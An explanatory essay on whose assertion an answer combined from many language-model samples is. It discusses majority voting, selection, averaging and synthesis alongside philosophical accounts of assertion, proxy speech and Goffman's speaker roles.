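# Whose assertion is an answer combined from many AI samples?

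## How many sampled answers become one

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. This usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Many AI systems make use of this variation by running the model several times on one question and combining the results into the single answer the user receives. Researchers call this parallel thinking and consider it a form of test-time scaling, which means using more computation to answer a question rather than to train the model.

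The combined answer reads like any other, so a user will normally take a statement such as "The bridge opened in 1932" as a claim that somebody or something is making. Philosophers call making such a claim "assertion". Whether a language model can assert anything is disputed even when the user receives the text of a single run. Combining adds another difficulty, because several runs and at least one further procedure produced the answer, and it is unclear which of them, if any, is making the claim. It is also unclear what the answer shows about what the system believes.

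### How a model samples text

Models read and write tokens, units that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a separate procedure, the decoder, picks one token. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

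where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that whoever runs the model can change.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, which stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which give probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019 at temperature 1. A "greedy" decoder always picks the most likely token, whereas a sampling decoder uses a pseudo-random number to pick one. With sampling at temperature 1, this agent does something other than look up the order in roughly 36 runs out of 100. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order to 0.869, and raising it to 2 reduces that probability to 0.453, though the model's scores don't change.

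The chosen token then joins the text, the model computes new scores for the longer text, and the loop repeats. One different token early on can send everything after it another way. A complete run is a trajectory, or sample: usually some reasoning followed by an answer. For a prompt $x$ and a trajectory $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, the probability of the whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

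$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The output distribution consists of these probabilities for all possible trajectories. It depends on the model, the prompt and the decoder settings. For instance, *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses a temperature of 0.6 and lets the decoder consider at most the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Changing those numbers changes the distribution, even if the model stays the same.

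Many trajectories end in the same answer by different routes. Adding up the probabilities of all trajectories that end in answer $a$ gives the answer distribution:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{y \text{ ending in } a} P(y \mid x)$$

*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers a problem with 42 with probability 70% and with 105 with probability 30%. Each figure is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that end in that answer. In practice no component of the system computes this sum, because there are too many sequences. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ sequences of only twenty tokens, and a reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens. A developer can instead sample repeatedly and count the answers. The fraction of samples that end in a given answer, its vote share, estimates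 that answer's probability.

Commercial services return varying texts even at temperature 0, where the decoder makes no random draw. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the last digits, and that order depends on how many requests the server handles together. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, identifies this changing load as the main cause. The resulting differences are tiny, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models a rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of thought. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the token probabilities themselves and found that the shifts are negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A single, fixed output distribution is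 therefore something of an idealisation, because on a real server the probabilities shift a little from run to run, most of all where no token is a clear favourite.

Developers add voting, reranking and verification around the model, so the network itself does not try several lines of thought and pick the best. Hydari and Iqbal stress that a standard network applies the same layers in the same order every time and does not branch at random inside.

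### From N samples to one answer

Wang and colleagues write the general form of such a procedure as

$$\hat{y} = F(y^1, \dots, y^N)$$

where $y^1$ to $y^N$ are the samples (whole trajectories now, no longer single tokens), $F$ is the aggregator and $\hat{y}$ is the issued answer, the one that the user finally receives. The notation hides two differences that matter later. One is how much of each sample $F$ takes in. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) splits every sample into a thinking trace and a solution, and hands only the solutions to the aggregator. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) draws the line between fixed rules, which discard the reasoning, and models, which can read it. The other difference is whether $F$ is itself a matter of chance. Counting votes is not, ties aside. When a model writes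 the final answer, however, that answer is one more random draw, now from a distribution that depends on the samples, and the same ten samples could yield two different answers on two attempts.

Researchers who classify aggregators disagree about where majority voting belongs. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OPE*, place it among "summary" methods, together with systems that merge several chains of reasoning into one text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PARALLELMUSE*, place it under answer selection. Both classifications are reasonable, since a vote returns an answer that some samples already gave but needs all the samples to find it. For deciding whose assertion the answer is, it is more useful to classify aggregators by how the final answer relates to the samples.

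In an invented example, a user asks what year a certain bridge opened. The system draws ten samples, each giving a single year. Six give 1932, three give 1934 and one gives 1929. Four aggregators turn these samples into four different answers.

| Aggregator | What it does | Issued answer | Samples that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Returns the most frequent answer | 1932 | Six |
| Selection | A verifier scores the samples and returns the top one | 1934 | Three, one of which the verifier picked |
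| Averaging | Returns the mean of the numbers | 1932.3 | None |
| Synthesis | A further model call reads the samples and writes a new answer | "Finished in 1932, opened in 1934" | None |

Voting compares final answers, not the texts that contain them. The program has to extract "1932" from six differently worded responses and count them as the same answer. As the number of samples grows, the winner settles on the answer the model is most likely to give. The six runs may have reached 1932 by six different lines of reasoning, some of them bad. The vote does not supply an explanation, so if the user wants one, the system must either reuse the text of one of the six runs or have a new text written.

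A selector returns one sample unchanged, with its reasoning if the developers wish. The usual selector is a reward model or verifier, a second model that scores each candidate, but developers can also prompt the original model to choose among its own samples. Developers want selection because the majority can stay wrong even as they draw more samples. Guo and colleagues drew 256 samples per problem from a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on a set of hard competition problems. The chance that at least one sample was correct kept rising with the number of samples, while the accuracy of the majority answer levelled off after about 20. So on some problems, the samples included the right answer, but a wrong answer was more common. A good enough verifier could find the right one, as the verifier in the bridge example would if the bridge did open in 1934.

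Averaging suits quantities, though a mean of calendar years makes little sense. It is best suited to forecasting, where each sample gives a probability. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found that the plain mean of many forecasts from a language model was hard to beat. When they asked a model to read and weigh all the forecasts, it did substantially worse than the mean, apparently because it gave too much weight to outliers. In their finished system, a supervisor agent looks for points on which the individual forecasts disagree, runs further searches to settle them and produces a combined probability. A statistical correction then pushes that probability away from 0.5, since language models tend to hedge. The published number can therefore be one that neither a forecasting agent nor the supervisor gave.

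The median of an odd number of samples, unlike the mean, is always a value from one of them. (In the bridge example, with ten samples, the median happens to be 1932.) But an answer with several parts can still fail to match any one sample. The system in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026), which predicts whether announced company mergers will go through, samples a model five times. It takes the median probability and the median number of days to completion, and it has GPT-5 consolidate the five draft reports into one. The probability may match one sample and the number of days another, while the consolidated report matches none.

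In synthesis, the combined answer departs from the samples by design. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) describes a system that merges the responses of three different models and whose output can differ from every input. The synthesizer may not see the samples in full. Li and colleagues first compress each trajectory into a short structured report, and the final model call receives only these reports, with instructions not to treat agreement among them as the mark of correctness. In the bridge example, six samples gave 1932 as the year of opening, and none mentioned when construction finished. The synthesized sentence denies that the bridge opened in 1932 and adds a date for the end of construction. This is a sensible guess at why the samples disagreed, since people do confuse the two dates, but it is a new claim.

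### Who could be speaking

When a user receives the output of a single run, the same process, or nearly the same, composes the words and delivers them. Aggregation separates these two steps. Under voting and selection, at least one trajectory contains the issued answer, but no trajectory issues it as the system's answer, because that answer has not yet been chosen at the time of sampling. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) observes that a model generating in parallel ordinarily has no information that its outputs will be combined. The paper treats this as a defect because it leads to redundant samples, and describes training the model to produce varied solutions that a later stage can use. A sample from a model trained this way seems more like a contribution to an answer than an answer to the user.

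Asking which samples changed the result does not identify a single speaker either. If one of the six runs for 1932 had returned 1934 instead, the count would be five to four and the vote would still return 1932. Flipping the result takes two such changes, so no single one of the six decides it, although each contains the answer. With the mean, moving any one sample by a year moves the result by 0.1, so every sample affects an answer that none of them contains. Selection comes closest to providing one sample that both contains the issued answer and is responsible for it, but that sample shares the responsibility with a verifier that wrote none of the words. Under synthesis, the answer may not appear in any sample, and how much each sample mattered depends on how the last model call used it.

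That leaves these candidates for the speaker:

- The output distribution, meaning the model's overall tendency to answer one way or another. Voting fits it best, as the vote estimates which answer the distribution favours.
- The selector. In the example its score is the reason why the user reads 1934 and not 1932.
- The final model call, which under synthesis composed the very sentence that the user reads. Plain voting and averaging have no such call.
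- The composite system, that is, the model, the sampling procedure and the aggregator taken together. It is there whichever aggregator the developers chose.
- The conversation, or the character who appears in it: the assistant whom the user addresses under one name and who will have to reply if the user asks "How do you know?"
- The operator, the company or person who runs the system, decided how to combine the samples and puts the result in front of the user. The assertion would then be a proxy assertion, one that a party makes through words that something else produces on its behalf.
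- Nobody. The answer would carry information about the bridge much as a thermometer reading carries information about the weather, without anyone having asserted it.

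## What assertion requires, and what makes an assertion someone's

A speaker can produce a sentence without asserting it. Someone who says "If it is raining, the match is off" says the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is. The logician Gottlob Frege therefore separated the content of an utterance from its force, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* explains. Content is the proposition, and force is what the speaker does with it, such as claiming it, asking about it or wishing for it. Six samples in the bridge example have the content "the bridge opened in 1932", but they might lack the force of an assertion, as a line in a discarded draft does.

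### Three accounts of assertion

One answer, which goes back at least to Kant, is that to assert something is to express a belief in it. Lies are a difficulty because liars assert what they don't believe. The philosophers Kent Bach and Robert Harnish address this by defining "express" in terms of intention. On their analysis, a speaker asserts that the bridge opened in 1932 if she expresses both the belief that it did and the intention that her hearer believe it too. She expresses a belief if she intends the hearer to take her words as a reason to think she has it, which a liar also intends. Assertion does seem to be linked to belief, because "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining" sounds self-defeating even though it could be true. But the analysis demands a lot of speakers, because they need intentions about how other people will interpret their intentions.

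Timothy Williamson started a different line of thought with the rule that you should assert something only if you know it. On his view, an act is an assertion because this rule applies to it, so a lie breaks the rule but is still an assertion. His best-known argument concerns a fair lottery whose result nobody present knows. It seems wrong to tell a friend flatly "Your ticket did not win", however many tickets there were, and the rule explains this because you don't know that the ticket lost. A system that returns 1932 because six out of ten samples gave that answer seems to be in a similar or worse position, since a vote share is not even a probability that the answer is true.

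Critics find the knowledge rule too strict. Jennifer Lackey imagines a teacher, Stella, who firmly believes in creationism but recognises that the evidence favours evolution, and who tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella seems to assert this properly, though she doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it. Lackey and others think good justification is enough. Early experiments on ordinary speakers favoured rules that require truth, but later ones favoured justification, partly because participants in the early studies seem to have read "should she say it?" as a question about what would serve the speaker's aims. This dispute matters less than it may appear for the question of whose assertion an answer is, because a rule about what the speaker must know, or have justification for, applies only once there is a speaker. When several parties contribute to an answer,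 the rule doesn't determine which of them has to meet it.

The third account defines assertion by its consequences. The philosopher C. S. Peirce compared asserting to signing a contract, and Marsili, in *The definition of assertion*, divides the resulting commitment into two parts. The speaker becomes accountable, meaning others may criticise her if the claim is false. She also takes on what Marsili calls discursive responsibility. If someone legitimately asks "Is that true?", she has to give grounds, refer the questioner to a person she relied on, or take the claim back. Someone who has merely guessed has no such obligation and can reply that she doesn't know. Marsili adds that the commitment amounts to an assertion only if the speaker acquires it by explicitly presenting the proposition as true.

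Of the three accounts, this one depends least on the speaker's inner life, so it is the easiest to extend to companies and perhaps to machines. But it requires a party that can bear the responsibility, and most of the argument about chatbots is over whether there is such a party.

### Do chatbots assert at all?

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. People keep using chatbots because the output is informative often enough, so informing people is arguably part of what chatbots are for. Chatbots also seem to switch between kinds of speech act. People worry about made-up facts in a chatbot's answers but not in its short stories, which suggests that only the answers present them as true. And chatbots defend, explain and withdraw their statements much as people do. Williams and Bayne also list reasons for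 doubt. Chatbots may not understand their own sentences, may lack beliefs and intentions, may be poor at tracking what hearers think, and may not be subject to the norms that govern assertion.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, take up the last of these. They require that an entity's outputs have a descriptive function and that the agents it deals with be able to sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement, since its function is to produce likely text. Further training for correct or well-supported answers may give a model the right function, but it still fails the second. As Williams and Bayne set out the argument, sanctions require that people keep track of a speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Chatbots may meet the first two of these conditions, because developers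 use people's ratings to train them, but they fail the third if nothing is good or bad for them.

Butlin and Viebahn support the third condition by imagining a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its record of errors, yet it seems absurd to say that it asserts the temperature or that pressing the button punishes it. Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer lacks much else besides interests. It can't explain a reading or switch from informing to joking, and it has nothing like a belief. They add that losing credibility is hardly bad for a toddler, yet we don't conclude that toddlers have no part in assertion.

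Williams and Bayne use toddlers to illustrate a middle position. A child who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" meets only some of the requirements for assertion. They call this proto-assertion and put chatbots in the same broad category, though with a different mix of abilities. As evidence of belief-like states, they cite experiments by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found directions in the internal activity of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. Pushing the activity along those directions made the models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. The main objection comes from Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, who doubt that anything can be a promise or an assertion to some degree. Williams and Bayne reply that children acquire the underlying capacities gradually, as they do with walking. That is convincing about capacities, but it is less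 clear that it settles the status of a particular statement. Calling the answer "1932" partly an assertion does little to tell a user whether anyone is answerable for it.

Fintan Mallory avoids degrees of assertion by treating conversation with a chatbot as make-believe, a view called fictionalism. The user treats the chatbot as a character who asserts things, much as children treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. This explains why the exchange feels like conversation without crediting the machine with beliefs or responsibilities. Williams and Bayne object that this view leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop. They think a chatbot also seems closer to a real speaker in substance. Fictionalism does suit combined answers in one way, because the story can contain a single speaker however many samples the system draws.

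A more demanding argument, from Almotahari's *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025), is that chatbots can't assert because they aren't cooperative. His model is the case where one person passes on knowledge by giving their word. That requires a cooperative speaker, one who takes proper account of the hearer's goal in the conversation and acts accordingly. Almotahari calls this attitude discursive respect. He holds that within a joint project it demands respect in return, because anyone who benefits from it without reciprocating is free-riding. He argues that we owe chatbots no such respect, and concludes that they don't have it for us.

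The usual reply is that the speaker's attitudes make no difference to what the hearer learns. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller give the example of an airport announcement, which informs passengers in the same way whether an employee or a computer makes it. Even if only the employee strictly asserts, they argue, the computer does something close enough, which they call "quasi-assertion". Almotahari answers that if quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, chatbots can't do it, and if it doesn't, it is a different way of passing on knowledge. He concedes that reserving "assertion" for this one kind of speech is partly a choice of terminology, so someone who uses the word more broadly can accept much of his argument. His opponents can also reverse the argument and conclude from the apparent helpfulness of chatbots that we do owe them some consideration.

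Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. Language models respond to norms, since they adjust and repair their statements when users correct them, but they don't own those norms, meaning they don't treat their claims as commitments for which others can hold them to account. Most parties to the dispute could accept both points and still disagree about whether responding to norms is enough to call the output assertion.

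The same considerations apply more to some parts of a system that combines samples than to others. A program that counts votes has none of the features on Williams and Bayne's list, so it is like the thermometer. A verifier that outputs only a score has few of them, and a model call that writes the final answer has as many as an ordinary chatbot. If chatbots can't assert, none of these parts can, and we would have to look for an asserter among the people involved with the system.

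### Asserting through a machine

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, discusses an earlier generation of text-generating programs, such as those that give route directions, but his proposal applies to newer ones too. He imagines that a father, Bart, sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour. Bart doesn't know the price or the brands, so he leaves the details to her. Lisa needs enough skill with words to get the flour, but anyone who wants to know why they bought it should ask Bart. Nickel divides artificial speech in the same way. The machine supplies the content and form, while the force comes from whoever bears ultimate responsibility, normally the person or company that deploys it. He allows that sometimes this may be nobody, and he expects law and convention to settle many cases. For example, if an airline tried to disown tickets that its automated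 agent sold at yesterday's prices, courts would have to decide whether it could.

Williams and Bayne have two objections to this proxy view. Lisa's request is easy to trace to Bart because he wanted flour, but nobody at the company that runs a chatbot wanted to tell this user that the bridge opened in 1932. Green and Michel have a better case, in which a police department's AI system issues traffic fines with the department's implicit endorsement, but most chatbot conversations are nothing like that.

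The second objection, which Williams and Bayne take from Butlin and Viebahn, applies even to the police department. It rests on a distinction between two kinds of proxy. A conduit only reads out a script, and the script's owner makes the assertion. A spokesperson has freedom to interpret and does make assertions, about what her employer thinks. If the chatbot is a conduit, the proxy view leaves out everything that makes chatbots more impressive than talking clocks. If it is a spokesperson, it needs the understanding and attitudes that the proxy view was supposed to make unnecessary. The first half of this dilemma seems weaker when the question is who is responsible for an answer, because a machine can do sophisticated work in composing a text without being responsible for it.

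Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, objects to the view on different grounds. He imagines an assistant, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning in its owner's home. If it wrongly tells her that the sun is shining, he thinks blaming Amazon would be misplaced, since the company may be responsible for a defective product but not for each remark. A speaker owes the truth to a particular hearer, and neither the company nor its engineers seem to owe her that. Löhr concludes that we must either widen our notion of responsibility to include such machines or accept that they don't really speak. Much of his case depends on the assistant learning after it is sold, which takes its behaviour out of the maker's control. That argument is weaker for a model that its operator has finished training and can test.

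It is weaker still when the operator chooses how to combine samples. Voting over many samples makes the answer vary less between attempts, and so easier to predict. Choosing a selector gives the operator even more influence, because the operator then sets the standard for which answer is sent. Nickel describes a coffee retailer that pays engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. He counts the directions as insincere speech, with the insincerity built into the design. An operator could do the same without changing the model, by installing a verifier that gives higher scores to answers that mention a sponsor.

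Honest choices of this kind concern method, though. An operator who sets ten samples and a majority vote has no view about the bridge, and would have issued the answer 1934 just as readily. Similarly, a newspaper may require two independent sources for every story. This policy shows care, but a story is the paper's claim because the paper prints it as true. Choosing the number of samples and the selector makes an operator answerable for the procedure, for instance for keeping a verifier it knows to be faulty, but that choice alone does not make each answer the operator's assertion.

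Endorsement in advance could do so. A bank that tells customers to rely on its assistant's answers about fees has endorsed those answers before the system generates them, while a company that warns users to check everything has withheld at least some of that endorsement. The principal may also be the user. Leighton notes that when someone asks a model to draft an email, the communicative aims come from the person. If she sends the email, the assertion is hers, whether the draft came from one sample or fifty.

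### Five tests for whose assertion it is

The sociologist Erving Goffman, in his 1979 essay *Footing*, divided the everyday idea of a speaker into three roles. The animator voices the words. The author chooses the sentiments and the wording. The principal is the party whose position the words state. One person usually fills all three roles, so it is normally easy to tell who said something. Nickel considers the machine the animator and author, and the company the principal.

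Goffman's author both composes and chooses, and systems with a selector split these jobs between two components. His scheme also has no separate place for someone like an editor, who writes nothing but decides what gets printed. Adding that role, and combining Goffman's scheme with the accounts of assertion, gives five tests:

1. Origin of the content: which party first produced the claim, as opposed to passing it on or rewording it? Nickel counts translation and summarising programs as mere media because they re-convey messages that others have formulated.
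2. Control over issue: which party could have held back this particular answer or sent another? Setting a general policy gives a weaker kind of control.
3. Endorsement: which party presents the claim as true on its own account, and so becomes open to criticism if it is false?
4. Defence or retraction: if the user asks "Is that true?", which party can give grounds or withdraw the claim? A party may owe an answer that it is unable to give, so it helps to ask about duty and ability separately.
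5. Belief: whose belief, if anyone's, does the sentence express? Stella's case suggests that a speaker can fail this test and still assert.

The five tests do not define assertion, and a party need not pass all of them. Two invented human cases show how much the results can differ from one test to another. In the first, a minister tells his press secretary that he knew nothing about a contract before March, and she tells reporters this in her own words. In the second, a ghostwriter drafts an article for a chief executive. He adds a claim from his own research that her new factory will halve local unemployment, and she reads and signs the draft.

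| Test | Press secretary's statement | Ghostwritten article |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the content | The minister, though the wording is hers | The ghostwriter |
| Control over issue | The secretary, at the moment of speaking | The executive |
| Endorsement | The minister | The executive |
| Defence or retraction | The secretary on the spot, the minister in the end | The executive owes it, but the ghostwriter has the evidence |
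| Belief | The minister's, if he is sincere; the secretary may have doubts | The executive's, if the draft convinced her |

Small changes to the case can change the results. If a reporter asks about something the minister never discussed with his secretary, and she works out what he would say, the claim originates with her. On Butlin and Viebahn's account of spokespeople, she also makes her own assertion about the minister's position, so one sentence can involve two claims with two different speakers.

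Or suppose the executive signs the article without reading it. She has no belief about the factory's effect on unemployment, and the claim is entirely the ghostwriter's work. Readers can still hold her to it, and saying she never read it would make things worse for her. An operator whose system sends out answers that no employee has seen is in a similar position, though the executive could have read her article and no operator could read every answer.

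How to weigh a split result depends on which account of assertion one accepts. Someone who thinks assertion expresses belief will look first to the fifth test, and may conclude that the executive asserts nothing in an article she hasn't read. The commitment account gives most weight to endorsement and to defence or retraction. It handles the unread article better, because the executive's signature entitles readers to demand an explanation from her. The ghostwriter owes them none, despite having thought of the claim and written the whole article.

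## Majority voting, and the case for the output distribution as speaker

The case for treating the output distribution as the speaker is strongest with majority voting, because the aggregator seems to do so little. It only counts final answers, without writing text or assessing reasoning. Whether the result can be attributed to the distribution depends on what the count measures.

### What a vote estimates

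Voting over samples is known as self-consistency, a name from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They used chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples in the prompt lead the model to write out its reasoning before answering. Instead of one greedy run, they drew $m$ samples and split each into a pair $(r_i, a_i)$, where $r_i$ is the reasoning and $a_i$ the final answer. They then ignored every $r_i$ and returned

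$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ equals 1 if sample $i$ ends in answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for $a$, and the formula picks the answer with the most votes.

The vote reflects the answer distribution because it ignores the reasoning. Since the count treats all routes to $a$ alike, the chance that any one sample adds a vote for $a$ is $P(a \mid x)$, the combined probability of all trajectories that end in $a$. On average, $a$ receives $m \cdot P(a \mid x)$ of the $m$ votes. As $m$ grows, its vote share converges to $P(a \mid x)$ by the law of large numbers, and the winner settles on the answer with the largest total probability. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the vote as a Monte Carlo estimate,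 which uses random draws to estimate a quantity that is too hard to compute directly.

The answer with the highest total probability may differ from the answer that the most likely trajectory ends in. Suppose a model can produce only six trajectories for some question. Four have probability 0.15 each and end in A, one has probability 0.30 and ends in B, and one has probability 0.10 and ends in C. The most likely trajectory ends in B, but A's total probability is 0.60, so a vote over enough samples returns A.

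Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, turn this difference into a choice between two methods. To sharpen a distribution is to raise every probability to some power above 1 and rescale the results so that they add up to 1, which makes the likeliest items likelier still. Earlier methods sharpened the probabilities of whole trajectories. Marginal sharpening applies the power to the answer totals instead. With a power of 3, the two methods lead to opposite results in the example:

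| Answer | Trajectories | Total probability | After sharpening trajectories | After sharpening totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four at 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| B | One at 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| C | One at 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | Under 0.01 |

As the power increases, marginal sharpening puts all the probability on A, the answer a vote with unlimited samples would also choose. The choice also affects accuracy in practice. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the small model Qwen3-1.7B answered 80.6% correctly with ordinary sampling and 76.2% when Arzhantsev and colleagues sharpened whole trajectories. A vote over 32 samples reached 92.0%.

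### When voting helps

In the original experiments, voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of a version of GPT-3 from 60.1% to 78.0%. These models are long out of date, but Wang and colleagues' explanation is still the usual one. They proposed that sound lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers.

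They also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its trajectory, but PaLM's accuracy on the same problems was then only 59.9%. Likely trajectories already turn up more often, so this weighting counts their probability twice and doesn't follow the distribution more closely. In the six-trajectory example, it would tie B with A. Correcting the weights for length made them nearly equal, and accuracy was 74.1%, about the same as with a plain vote.

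Voting fails when too many samples make the same mistake. As Bay and Yearick (2026) stress in *When More Sampling Hurts*, the vote converges on the most common answer, whether it is right or wrong. If that answer is wrong, extra samples make the vote more likely to return it. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, using 64 samples per question. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

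Both results can hold because the gains were fewer but larger. If the right answer has probability 0.35 and a wrong one 0.45, a single sample is right 35% of the time and a very large vote is almost never right. If the right answer has probability 0.40 and no other answer has as much, a large vote raises accuracy from 40% to nearly 100%. The two models are small, and neither was trained for long reasoning, so these rates are weak evidence about current frontier systems. The mechanism doesn't depend on size, though. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) sorted questions by difficulty and found the same pattern, with voting helping on easy questions and making no difference or doing harm on hard ones.

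An average can also hide the effects of trying to improve on the vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separates rescues, where a method replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one, from regressions, where it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When the replacement answers came from running programs, settings with similar gains in accuracy had different numbers of regressions.

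### The argument that the distribution speaks

An official who counts the ballots in an election doesn't choose the winner, but only establishes whom the electorate chose. The case for the output distribution as speaker is similar. Under voting, the system gives the answer with the largest total probability. That answer was settled before the system drew any samples, and the vote only reveals it. If a procedure only reveals an answer that something else determined, the answer belongs to that other thing and not to the procedure, so here it belongs to the distribution.

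The opening premise holds only for an unlimited number of samples. Let A have probability 0.6 and B 0.4. B wins a vote of five if it gets at least three votes, and the chance of that is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.4^k\, 0.6^{5-k} \approx 0.317$$

So the system returns B 31.7% of the time. With 25 samples it returns B about 15% of the time, and with 101 samples about 2%.

Votes over five samples are common enough for this to matter. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) examined such votes for two small models, Qwen and Gemma. Qwen's five samples contained 3.8 different answers on average, and the winner had at most two votes on 72% of questions. When voting did harm, the winner had at most two votes in 80–90% of cases, and the right answer was among the samples but lost in 42–67%. The paper infers that drawing more samples is not the obvious remedy. That may be so, but five samples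 can't show whether the right answer was less probable than the winner or lost by chance.

For the bridge, the vote was six for 1932, three for 1934 and one for 1929. Li and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for when one can conclude, at the usual 5% level, that the leading answer is also the model's most probable one. With $N$ samples, the gap between the two leading vote shares should be at least $1.16/\sqrt{N}$. For ten samples that is 0.37, and the gap here is 0.3, so it would be unsafe to tell the user that 1932 is the model's most probable answer.

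Suppose that A has probability 0.6 and the system returns B. Someone who defends the distribution as speaker could call B a misreport, like an election result after a miscount. In that case the distribution didn't assert B, so either another party did or nobody did. Who the speaker is would then depend on which samples happened to be drawn. The user can't tell whether the system returned the most probable answer, and has the same reason to ask for grounds or a correction either way. On the commitment account of assertion, it would be odd if the party who owes these changed from one attempt to the next.

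The defender could instead say that B is the distribution's answer too, because the distribution gave it a real chance. But the distribution also gave a real chance to a single sample that ends in B, or in C in the earlier example. If everything the distribution can produce is its answer, the vote no longer matters to the argument. A more careful defender could cite the probabilities of the vote's results, which for five samples are 0.683 for A and 0.317 for B. These probabilities do describe the issued answer, but they change with the number of samples and the rule for ties, so they belong to the composite system and not to the model alone.

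Another problem with the claim that the matter was settled before sampling is that it requires a single distribution for the vote to reveal. Li and colleagues found that raising the temperature made single samples less accurate but made votes over many samples more accurate, often up to a temperature near 1.0. With unlimited samples, a vote's accuracy depends only on how often the most probable answer is right, so on some questions the most probable answer must change with the temperature. The operator chooses the temperature, and so has some influence over which answer wins the vote.

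Their own method goes further and changes the temperature during sampling. After five samples, it raises or lowers the temperature depending on how far ahead the leading answer is, then adjusts the temperature again halfway through. The final vote includes all the samples, which may come from three different distributions. In that case, the winner can't be treated as the most likely answer of a single output distribution.

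### Whether a distribution can assert anything

Even with unlimited samples and a fixed temperature, the step from "this answer is favoured" to "this answer is asserted" needs support. A person who would say "1932" six times out of ten when asked about the bridge has a tendency to say it, but if nobody asks her, she hasn't asserted it. A researcher who worked out her tendency from brain scans and published "1932" would have reported something about her, and any assertion about the bridge would be the researcher's.

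The comparison with an electorate doesn't support treating the distribution as the speaker. Election law makes a certain count of ballots the electorate's choice, and voters cast their ballots knowing this. Nothing comparable makes a count of samples the distribution's act, and a model that generates samples in parallel ordinarily has no information that a vote will follow.

A probability distribution also can't act, because it is a mathematical description of what a model would do with a given prompt and settings. It can't take a claim back, because it doesn't last through a conversation. Once the user adds "Are you sure?", the prompt is longer and the model's next words come from another distribution. If distributions were the speakers, one would say 1932 and a different one would later withdraw it, though one might expect the same party to do both.

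The natural reply is that "the distribution" is just a way of talking about the model, which is real and persists. This is a better proposal, but it gives up the distribution as speaker, and the model's outputs still conflict. If producing a sample counts as asserting its answer, the model has asserted three incompatible dates for the bridge. If it doesn't, the model has asserted nothing so far, and a further act is needed to present 1932 to the user.

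Nor do the minority samples look like half-hearted versions of the majority view. Bahuguna compared the probability of the option letter that Qwen2.5-7B wrote at the end of its reasoning with that of the next-best letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the typical ratio was hundreds of millions to one. By the time a run reached its answer, then, almost no uncertainty was left within it. The division between answers showed up only across runs, and no single run expressed it. (Whether a vote share of 60% amounts to a credence of 0.6 is a separate matter.)

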